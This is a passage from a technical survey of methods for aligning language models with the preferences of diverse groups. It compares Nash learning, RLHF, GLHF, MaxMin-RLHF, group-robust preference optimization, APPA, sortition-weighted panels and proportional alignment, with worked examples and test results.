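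for all utilities between 0 and 1. Now let the first response come from the Nash policy and the second from the best policy. The Nash policy loses to nothing on average, so its average margin is at least 0. Averaging both sides over members and responses gives 0 ≤ (β/2) × AvgUtil(Nash) − s × AvgUtil(best), and therefore

AvgUtil(best) / AvgUtil(Nash) ≤ (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit on Nash learning's distortion |
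|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 5.00 |

For large β, the limit is close to β/2. It gets worse as answers become more reliable, because it is then harder to tell how much members care.

No other method can guarantee a better limit with one comparison per member. To see why, suppose β is 4 and 17% of members value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 83% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50/50. The special response has an average utility of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of each of the others, but nobody can tell from the data which response is special. If there are many responses, any method will probably miss it. Ge and colleagues could find the response with the highest average utility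 from one comparison each because they assumed that everyone's preferences were equally strong.

Asking each member several questions doesn't improve the worst case for Nash learning or the Borda count. The bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies to both, because it covers any rule that avoids responses that lose to all others. It might not apply to a rule that uses the links between one person's answers.

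RLHF has weaker guarantees in this analysis. If training places no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF follows the Borda count, and its distortion is at least about β for large β (twice that of Nash learning) and at most on the order of β². Real training does limit this movement, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound based on β. Nash learning keeps the same bound in all these cases.

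### A defense of RLHF

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is a decent method for maximizing average utility. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the earlier one. Unlike the earlier paper, the new analysis uses reward clipping, which cuts off extreme values of the fitted rewards before training the policy, and separates cases by how closely the compared responses match those of the original model.

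Oko and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between these two sources of responses. They measure the mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources, taken in either direction. In a typical range of training settings, the distortion of RLHF with clipping grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. If some responses are up to 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's own output, B is about 4.6. With no mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning.

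*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that the last result matches Nash learning's rate of growth but not its exact limit. That result also requires that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the original model, that β is at least 1 and that data are unlimited. So both papers give Nash learning the stronger guarantee, but they differ on how worrying RLHF's worst case is. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

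The source of the drafts may therefore matter more to a community than the choice between the two methods. The moderators can meet the matching condition by drawing both drafts in each pair from the model they plan to train. A public dataset of other models' responses would probably not meet it.

### One policy for many overlapping groups

The methods so far give everyone the same lottery. If half of the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes, every lottery over these two responses has an average utility of 0.5. Choosing each user's response based on which half they belong to can raise the average to 1. Many assistants have some information about a user's group from account settings or stored memories.

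Brodkey and colleagues use it in Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), published in October 2026. Before training, the developers list K groups, which may overlap, and a fixed set of m responses to one prompt. Each user makes one comparison, and the system sees which groups the user belongs to. The aim is to find one policy that no single lottery beats on average within any group.

The developers could run Nash learning separately in each group if no groups overlapped. But a runner who has just joined the forum belongs to both the runners and the newcomers, and can receive only one response. In principle, the developers could give every combination of groups its own lottery, but ten groups can produce more than a thousand combinations, most with very little data.

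GLHF instead keeps one specialist for each group. A specialist is a lottery over the responses, together with a weight. Training repeats five steps:

1. A user arrives, and the system looks up the user's groups.
2. It averages the specialists of those groups, counting each in proportion to its weight times its learning rate.
3. It draws one response from this mix and a second one at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one.
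4. It scores the responses. The winner's score is the loser's share of the pair's combined probability in the mix, the loser's score is minus the winner's share, and all other responses score 0.
5. It updates the specialists of the user's groups and leaves the others unchanged.

The scoring rewards surprises, since a response that the mix rarely gives earns more for beating a common one. The updates are

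new weight = old weight × (1 + α × the specialist's average score)

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(η × score of y)

where α and η are learning rates that fall as a group supplies more data. The system also pulls a lottery back if it moves too far from the starting lottery, and makes a small correction whenever a learning rate falls.

Suppose the new runner's two specialists have equal weights, and both learning rates are 0.5. The newcomers' specialist favors B and the runners' specialist favors A. The mix gives A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. The runner compares A with B and picks A, so A scores 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B scores −0.3/0.8 = −0.375.

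| | Newcomers' specialist | Runners' specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery before (A, B, C) | 10%, 70%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Average score | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Share of the weight after | 45% | 55% |
| Lottery after (A, B, C) | 15%, 63%, 22% | 60%, 22%, 18% |

Ignoring the correction for falling learning rates, the next new runner would get A about 40% of the time and B about 41%. One answer has moved both lotteries toward A and shifted influence toward the specialist that predicted it better. The change would be smaller for a newcomer who doesn't run, because only the newcomers' specialist applies to that person.

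After training, the system averages the policies from all rounds. It can do this by picking a round at random for each user and using that round's mix.

### Why small groups matter more than many groups

Brodkey and colleagues measure GLHF's error in a group as the largest average margin by which any single lottery could beat its policy there. With high probability, the error for every group k is at most about

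8 × √(R × H / (T × p_k))

plus a smaller term. T is the total number of comparisons and p_k is the group's share of users, so T × p_k is roughly the number of comparisons from that group. R is m − 1 if the system chooses pairs as in step 3, and m(m − 1)/2 if it chooses them at random. H contains the limit on movement and the logarithm of K.

The group's size matters because only its members' answers update its specialist. The number of groups, K, has a small effect because a specialist that keeps beating the mix gains weight by multiplication. Each specialist starts with 1/K of the total weight, so it needs a number of steps proportional to log K to reach a large share. Each comparison moves weight between specialists without changing the total, since the mix's average score is always zero. Once a specialist has a large share, the mix largely follows it, and it can no longer beat the mix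 by much. Guaranteeing the result for all groups at once adds another log K.

The constants in the error bound are large. With four responses, six groups, 95% confidence and the movement limit used in the experiments, a group needs about 190,000 comparisons before the bound on its error falls to 0.1. With 600 groups of the same size instead of six, each would need roughly twice as many. For a group that makes up a fifth of 3,000 users, the bound guarantees nothing, because it is above 1, the largest margin possible.

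As the error shrinks, the upper bound on each group's distortion approaches the one for Nash learning, which is 1.31 at β = 2 and 2.07 at β = 4. Each group's distortion is measured against the best lottery for that group. If group membership gives no information about preferences, no method can guarantee lower distortion.

GLHF works better for groups whose members agree. For each group, Brodkey and colleagues calculate the gap between the average utility members would get from their own favorite responses and the average they would get from the group's best single lottery. At β = 4, GLHF's average utility falls below the best lottery's by at most about 1.07 times this gap, plus the sampling error. If the best lottery is worth 0.8 on average and the gap is 0.05, the distortion is at most about 1.07 with unlimited data. If everyone in a group has the same favorite and the movement limit allows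 the policy to give only that response, the distortion approaches 1. This is a reason for communities to define groups by what their members want from the assistant, which may have little to do with age or gender.

### Coffee ratings and synthetic readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a survey in which people had rated the same four coffees. They used 3,369 respondents and six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then measured utility from other respondents' ratings. In the main test, simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

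The second test used six fixed answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated each answer while playing 16 characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 synthetic respondents.

Worst-group distortion is the highest distortion in any group, averaged over repeated runs.

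| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, GLHF's distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-off group got about 93% of the utility its best lottery could provide, compared with 78% under Nash learning. Most of the improvement came from using groups, since GLHF with a single group did little better than Nash learning. With noise added to the answers (β = 4), the worst-group distortion on coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. On the synthetic ratings, it was 1.06 for GLHF and 1.32 for Nash learning.

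Serving the coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than Nash learning. Training on the whole population raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, which disliked what the majority wanted. The random lottery failed on the synthetic ratings partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. GLHF beat the random lottery only slightly on coffee, and with randomly chosen pairs it did slightly worse than the lottery at the two highest noise levels. The movement limit also kept every method fairly close to random, since no coffee could appear more than about 73% of the time.

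Choosing pairs as in step 3 also helped. On the synthetic ratings, 674 comparisons chosen this way gave about the same result as a full run with random pairs. Choosing pairs this way affected the final distortion less than using groups did.

None of the alternatives in the table was given the groups a user belonged to. The tests therefore show that group membership was useful, but not that GLHF uses it better than a simpler method would. The researchers also picked some groups because their preferences differed from the average, which gave GLHF more room to improve on the alternatives.

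GLHF learned how often to give each of four coffees or six answers, without fine-tuning a language model, and its thousand or more comparisons all concerned a single question. To cover every question a forum might ask, developers would need to combine it with a model that predicts preferences for new prompts and responses. The weight-loss forum's forty judgments are too few to train even the simple version. A platform that hosts thousands of forums is a more plausible user, because it could treat each forum as a group, and many people would belong to several.

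## Nash welfare and worst-off-group training when each group has little data

Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback can treat users differently by group. But sometimes a model has to give everyone the same response, for example because it doesn't know who is asking. Suppose a charity runs a weight-loss forum and a running forum, has a few dozen comparisons from each, and wants a single assistant for both. The charity has to estimate each forum's preferences from little data and then decide how to trade them off.

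The trade-off depends on the welfare function. Say the assistant could give three kinds of default advice, with these utilities for the two forums:

| Default advice | Weight-loss forum | Running forum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: exact calorie targets | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Y: calorie ranges | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 | 3 |
| Z: no numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Maximizing the mean selects X, maximizing the product selects Y, and maximizing the minimum selects Z. The product depends on proportional changes in utility, so moving from Y to Z lowers it, because the running forum's utility rises by a third and the weight-loss forum's falls by a third.

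### Estimating every group's rewards together

Zhong and colleagues developed a method for this situation that uses the product, or Nash welfare. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of r shared functions, as in low-rank models of individuals, and each shared function is itself a weighted sum of d known features of a response. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the shared functions and every group's weights together, using all the comparisons and a record of which group made each one.
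2. Around each group's estimated weights, mark out the range of weights that the data don't rule out.
3. For each policy, calculate the product of the groups' average utilities under the least favorable weights in those ranges.
4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case product.

Joint fitting needs less data per group because the groups share the cost of learning the functions. With 24 features, three shared functions and 24 groups, separate reward models have 24 × 24 = 576 numbers to estimate. The joint model has 72 for the shared functions and 72 for the groups' weights, or six per group instead of 24. When each group supplies n comparisons and there are M groups, Zhong and colleagues prove that the squared error in a group's estimated rewards is at most on the order of

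(r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n

with probability 1 − δ. The middle term is the cost of learning the shared functions, and it shrinks as more groups join. For a separate model, the corresponding bound grows with d/n.

The theorem covers only part of the small-data problem. It requires the number of comparisons from a group, n, to be well above the number of features, d, so a forum with forty comparisons would need far fewer than forty features. The groups' tastes must also differ enough for all the shared functions to be learned from their combined data.

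Steps 3 and 4 guard against selecting responses that score well only because there is little data. Suppose few of the running forum's comparisons involved calorie ranges, so that its utility for Y could be anywhere from 1 to 5, while every other utility in the table is known to within 0.5. The worst-case products are then 4.75 for X, 5.5 for Y and 12.25 for Z, so the method selects Z. More comparisons about calorie ranges could lead the method to select Y again.

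### Why more data doesn't rescue the pooled model

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine possible responses to each prompt. The groups formed three clusters of eight, and groups in the same cluster had similar tastes. In each cluster, four groups supplied n comparisons each and the other four supplied 2n each. They repeated the test 100 times for each value of n.

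The average error in the estimated rewards was 0.399 for joint fitting and 0.622 for separate fitting at n = 150, and 0.119 and 0.225 at n = 3,000. Error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so at n = 3,000 the separate models would have needed about 3.6 times as many comparisons to match the joint model. The joint method's policies also lost the least Nash welfare at every sample size. The separate models' policies improved with more data but still lost more.

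The two pooled models kept a substantial loss throughout. One counted every comparison equally and the other gave every group equal total weight, so unequal sample sizes can't explain the failure. The failure follows from the rewards that Zhong and colleagues list. For each prompt, three of the responses are specialists, worth at least 3 to one cluster and less than 0 to the other two. A fourth is a compromise, worth 0.5 to 0.75 to all three clusters. Every comparison is between a response and the same poor reference. The compromise wins 84% of its comparisons and each specialist wins about 74%, so a pooled model ranks the compromise first for all three prompts. More data makes the estimates of these percentages more precise but doesn't change the ranking.

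The best policy under Nash welfare lets the clusters take turns, with each getting its specialist on one prompt.

| Average reward | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One specialist each | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Taking turns is at least as good for every cluster. Finding this policy requires knowing which groups like which specialist, and pooling discards that information.

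Zhong and colleagues also scored the same policies by the mean and the minimum, without retraining for either. The joint method lost less than the pooled model on both measures at every sample size. With unlimited data, the listed rewards imply that its loss would be about half the pooled model's on each. So a policy chosen to maximize the product also did well on the other two measures, much as Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between welfare functions when choosing among drafts. But the test only compares the joint method with a pooled model, so it doesn't show that the choice among the three rules is unimportant. That choice can matter, since the policy that maximizes the mean uses Cluster 1's specialist on all three prompts and leaves the other two clusters below zero.

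The simulation is a small one, with no language model and no people, and its rewards fit the method's assumptions exactly.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Other researchers train directly for the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what is best for a given group by some minimum amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

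The method needs data showing which comparisons came from the same user, but it doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then refits each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In each round of training the language model, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

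In the main tests, GPT-4 played users from two groups with conflicting preferences, and the clustering put every user in the right group after four iterations. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 72% and a worse-than-random 42%.

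Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 take each group's point of view to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates for three pairs of groups.

| Pair and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal numbers | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1, minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
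| 2, majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2, minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3, majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3, minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minority than the pooled model trained on lopsided data. For the majority, it scored only about one point or less below the best pooled model across all ratios of users.

This comparison overstates the method's benefit, however, because the method's training users seem to have come from the two groups in equal numbers. Compared with the pooled model trained on equal numbers, the minority's gain falls to between 2 and 8 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a typical error of about 7 points. The models are also long outdated, so the results mainly show that worst-off-group training could work at all.

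Training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025) uses less by combining policies already trained for different preferences.

### Group-robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the same aim to direct preference optimization. They add the group's name to the prompt and give each group a weight. Training draws one comparison at a time, measures the model's loss on it and updates the weight of the group that made it:

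new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × loss × N/N_g)

Here η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. The factor N/N_g corrects for training drawing small groups less often. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups whose preferences the model has predicted badly so far therefore have more influence on later updates.

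In simulations with two groups, this method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. When the groups differed only in size, reweighting them by size closed much of the gap. When they were equally large but one was harder to learn, reweighting by size had no effect, but the adaptive weights still helped.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. They paired each country's most common answer to a question, marked as preferred, with another answer chosen at random. A version of their method based on Identity Preference Optimization raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Before this training, the model already did badly on the two countries that went on to gain the most weight, so small datasets weren't the only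 source of inequality. The researchers expect their method to have no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

Because the prompt names the group, the model can answer each country differently. Ramesh and colleagues show that, with no limit on what the policy can represent, training for the worst-off group and ordinary training have the same ideal solution, which is the best policy for each group. The groups compete only because a real model has limited capacity and data. The charity's assistant has a harder problem because it gives a single default answer, which can't suit both forums however large the model is.

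A high loss also doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. If a group's members split 50/50 on every pair, no model can get the loss below about 0.69. A unanimous group with a loss of 0.4 could still gain a lot from further training, but training would give the divided group more weight. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by measuring each group against the best lottery available to that group.

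### APPA

Both methods assume a developer can collect every group's data in one place. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) trains a shared model while each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the model's answers to the groups. Each group scores them with a small, federated few-shot predictor related to Group Preference Optimization and returns only the scores.

The server keeps a running average h of each group's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and gives the group a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are about 27% and 73%. The reward for an answer is close to a weighted average of the groups' scores. Every group keeps some influence, whereas MaxMin-RLHF follows only one group in each round. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average.

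Srewa and colleagues tested three small models on predicting the share of a group that chose each survey answer and on ranking the answers by popularity. Each cell in the table gives Gemma-2-2B's average score across groups, followed by its score for the worst-served group.

| Task | Average of groups' scores | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
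| Countries, ranking | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| US groups, shares | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups, ranking | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |

The paper's headline result, an improvement of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group, comes from the second row, where APPA scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. Averaging did unusually badly there. The same model scored 0.434 for its worst-served group before any training, so APPA raised that score by only 0.027. In the last row, the three methods are nearly tied for the worst-served group. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on the minimum beat APPA on the US groups' shares, with an average score of 0.823 against 0.780.

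Training on only the lowest group score did not reliably help the worst-off group. In the first row, the worst-served country scored slightly lower than it did under averaging. One possible reason is that each update discards the information in every other group's scores.

The scores measure agreement with the few-shot predictors, whose outputs Srewa and colleagues treat as each group's true preferences. If a predictor is wrong about a small group, training moves the model toward the error and the scores still improve.

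### Can anyone compare the groups' utilities?

All these methods compare how well different groups are doing, but the data don't say what one unit of utility in one forum is worth in the other. The opening example shows how much depends on this. Nothing about the running forum's preferences changes if we multiply its utilities by 3 or add 4 to them, but the winners do:

| Running forum's utilities | Mean selects | Product selects | Minimum selects |
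|---|---|---|---|
| As before | X | Y | Z |
| Multiplied by 3 | Z | Y | Y |
| Increased by 4 | X | X | Y |

Zhong and colleagues note that, within the power-mean family, only the product is unaffected by rescaling each group's utilities separately, and only the mean is unaffected by adding a different constant to each group's utilities. Using the minimum requires all groups' utilities to share both a unit and a zero.

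Comparisons don't give a group's rewards a zero or a unit that suits a welfare function. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't set a zero, so adding a constant to one group's rewards could change which group MaxMin-RLHF trains for. It does set a unit, but that unit reflects how consistently the group answers. If a forum splits 70/30 over two responses, the fitted gap between their rewards is 0.85, and if it splits 99/1, the gap is 4.6, so a divided forum looks as if it cares less about the choice.

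The constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward was 8.5 in the simulation, but their assumptions allow any constant above about 4.8. With a constant of 40, maximizing the product would give Cluster 1 its specialist on all three prompts, as maximizing the mean does, and the clusters would no longer take turns.

One response is to choose a welfare rule according to which changes of scale should not matter. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) classifies welfare rules this way and notes that rules like the mean assume a common unit that standard models of utility don't provide. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) replaces the power means with a family of rules whose rankings don't change when everyone's reward rises by the same amount. These rules would remove the problem with the constant of 8.5, but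 they still require a common unit, and shifting only one group's zero can still change the result.

The Nash bargaining solution chooses the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over a baseline, such as their utility from the charity's current assistant. The choice doesn't depend on the zero or unit of each group's utility scale. Subtracting the baseline cancels any change of zero, and a change of unit multiplies every option's product by the same number. The baseline must be something real that both forums can judge, and choosing it is a political decision. The rule considers only options that leave every group better off than the baseline, so each forum can veto a change that would harm it even slightly.

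Another approach is to measure something in the same unit for every group. Ramesh and colleagues use prediction loss, and Srewa and colleagues use similarity to survey answers. These numbers are comparable across groups, but they measure how well the model predicts a group, and a group that is easy to predict can still be badly served.

### When a tiny group steers the model

The minimum's sensitivity to noise matters more when groups have unequal amounts of data. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, but nine have supplied 1,000 comparisons each and the tenth only 40. The typical error in the tenth group's estimated utility is then about five times that of the others. That group will look worst off about 38% of the time, instead of the 10% expected with equal data, and training would then favor that group because of noise.

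Adjusting for thin data can make this worse. If the developers lower each group's estimate by two of its own standard errors, the tenth group looks worst off about 90% of the time. Zhong and colleagues' method avoids singling it out by using one margin of error for all groups. But the smallest dataset sets that margin, so one group with few comparisons widens it for every group. Group-robust preference optimization multiplies each loss by 100 for a group that supplies 1% of the data, so a few careless answers can shift the weights considerably.

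The mean is much less sensitive to such errors. The product is in between, and most sensitive to errors about groups with low utility. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which training minimizes

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss

with χ between 0 and 1. They leave open how to choose χ. APPA's running averages also help, because one unusual batch of scores changes a group's weight only a little. However, they can't correct a predictor that is consistently wrong about a group.

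Besides noise, another risk is that a group can gain influence by appearing dissatisfied. Zhong and colleagues assume that groups answer honestly, but they acknowledge later work showing that groups can benefit from misreporting under rules like theirs.

The most direct remedy is to collect more data where the estimates are worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* describes a way to do this when an AI model can guess each person's answers. The system collects real answers for some comparisons and uses the guesses for the rest. It chooses which answers to collect by how much each is expected to improve the accuracy of a person's labels, with extra weight for people whose labels are less accurate. Under the paper's main fairness setting, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for a person with an accuracy score of 0.7 as for one with 0.9. Because accuracy has the same scale for everyone,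 this use of a welfare function doesn't require comparing how satisfied people are.

In tests with synthetic people, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a model trained only on guessed labels and one trained only on true labels. The forum members' answers might be harder to guess. But the charity could apply the same principle without simulation, by putting its next forty questions to whichever forum's held-out answers its reward model predicts less accurately.

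## Representing a group in proportion: panels, policies and slates of statements

Under most of the methods so far, the weight-loss forum's assistant would always give A or always give B, so one camp would never get its favorite response. Proportional methods instead give each part of a group a share that matches its size. Developers can apply this idea when choosing whose comparisons to train on, setting how often a model gives each response, or writing up a group's views.

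### Panels that mirror a population

People who volunteer for a citizens' assembly usually differ from the public. Organisers correct for this with sortition, a lottery among the volunteers with quotas for age, gender and other characteristics. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) ran such a lottery on PRISM, the multi-country preference dataset. PRISM's participants talked with language models, scored several candidate responses at each turn and reported their demographics, which few public preference datasets record. After cleaning, the dataset contained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people.

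The hard panel is a group of 145 people, drawn once by lottery, who match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Developers train only on these people's comparisons. The quotas cover each characteristic separately and allow a deviation of about 10% from each target. No larger panel could meet them. The lottery makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, which keeps people with rare combinations of characteristics from having almost no chance of being selected.

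The soft panel keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of selection. Suppose the forum's moderators have 40 volunteers, 30 of them long-standing members and 10 newcomers. Newcomers make up half the forum, so a panel of ten needs five of each. A long-standing member has a 1 in 6 chance of selection and a newcomer has a 1 in 2 chance, so the soft panel gives each newcomer three times the weight of a long-standing member. The hard panel's training loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the soft panel's. Both schemes average each person's comparisons first, so nobody gains influence by answering more questions.

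Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier study. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked five models' answers to each question five times. The table gives average Borda scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

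| Training data | People | Comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full dataset | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model, using a tenth of the data, beat the full-data model in 62% of comparisons. The soft-panel model beat the full-data model in 52%.

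The hard panel probably didn't win because it was representative, since the soft panel has the same demographic target and did much worse. Both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on large ones, which suggests that dataset size mattered. Every model received the same number of updates, so training went through the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others', and the models' ranking stayed the same. But the retraining still went through the hard panel's data about 12 times. A model trained on data from 145 people drawn at random would have been a better check, but the comparison doesn't include one. It also uses only one draw of the panel.

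Comparing the soft panel with the full dataset avoids the problem of size, but the gain is only two percentage points. Some of that gain may come from counting each person equally, which the full-data model didn't do. The hard panel is meant to mirror the United States, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US sample.

Sortition changes whose comparisons are used but doesn't change the aggregation rule. If a panel reproduced the forum's 55/45 split exactly, a reward model trained on the panel's pooled comparisons would still rank B first, as the Borda count does.

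### Giving each camp its share of responses

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply proportionality to the responses. They treat everyone with the same first choice as one camp, and aim for the model to give each camp's first choice with a probability close to that camp's share of the population. In the forum, the assistant would give A about 55% of the time and B about 45%.

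Random dictatorship, which gives a randomly chosen member's favorite response, would represent the group in exact proportion. But it requires knowing members' first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't reveal. For example, if every pairwise vote is a tie, a response may be the favorite of a third of the members or of none.

The comparisons do limit how large each camp can be. Everyone in A's camp prefers A to every rival, so the camp can't be larger than A's smallest share in any pairwise vote. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and set

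probability of y = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

In the forum, A's smallest share is 0.55, B's is 0.45, and C's is 0 because nobody prefers C to B. The limits add up to 1, so the method gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, exactly in proportion. The match is less exact for the 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues, where the majorities form a cycle.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 35% | 39% | 26% |
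| Smallest pairwise share, u | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Probability under the method | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |

A's camp gets the smallest fraction of its proportional share here, 79%. Every camp gets at least its share divided by the sum of the limits, and developers can calculate that sum from the comparisons. The limits for any two responses add up to at most 1, so with M responses the sum is at most M/2, and every camp gets at least 2/M of its share. This is two-thirds with three responses, but only a fifth with ten. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee more for every population.

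The method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if a response moves up in someone's ranking, its probability doesn't fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets at least as much probability.
- Population-proportional alignment: the probability of each camp's favorite is at least some positive fraction of the camp's share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting its preferences, a camp can't raise its favorite's probability above a limit that depends on the camp's size. For this method, the limit is at most halfway between the camp's share and 100%.

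The Borda count fails the last two, and so do maximal lotteries, which Nash learning produces. In the forum, A's supporters could change the Borda count's result by misreporting their preferences, but under the proportional method neither camp can raise its favorite's probability that way.

However, paraphrases can distort the shares. If the list contains two versions of A and everyone is indifferent between them, each version wins 50% of the votes against the other and 55% against B. Each version then has a limit of 0.5 while B's remains 0.45, so together they get 69% of the probability instead of 55%. With six versions, they get 87%. A developer would have to merge near-identical drafts before applying the formula.

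### The price in win rate

Always choosing the Condorcet winner conflicts with proportionality because it gives no probability to the options other camps prefer. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise between the two by multiplying each u(y) by e^(βu(y)) before rescaling. In the forum, A's probability is 55% at β = 0 and about 77% at β = 10, and it approaches 100% as β grows.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 simulated comparisons in each run. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences between ten colors and on 52,000 general prompts. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for the general prompts, where groups differed in the expertise or style they wanted. The win rate is against a random choice of film or the original language model. The last column is the probability of the worst-served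 camp's favorite divided by that camp's share, so 1 would be fully proportional.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-served camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Colors | Proportional, β = 0 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Colors | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional, β = 0 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
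| Style | Proportional, β = 0 | 84% | 0.50 |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |

In the film test, the proportional method wins less often but leaves no camp out, as the theory predicts. The language-model tests are less convincing. With ten colors, exact pairwise shares would have guaranteed every camp at least 0.2, but the trained model reached only 0.09. The 10,000 comparisons covered 450 pairs, or about 22 per pair if spread evenly. At that number, each share has a typical error of about 11 percentage points, and taking the smallest of nine such shares tends to underestimate a camp's size. The forum's forty judgments would have the same problem unless the list of responses was very short.

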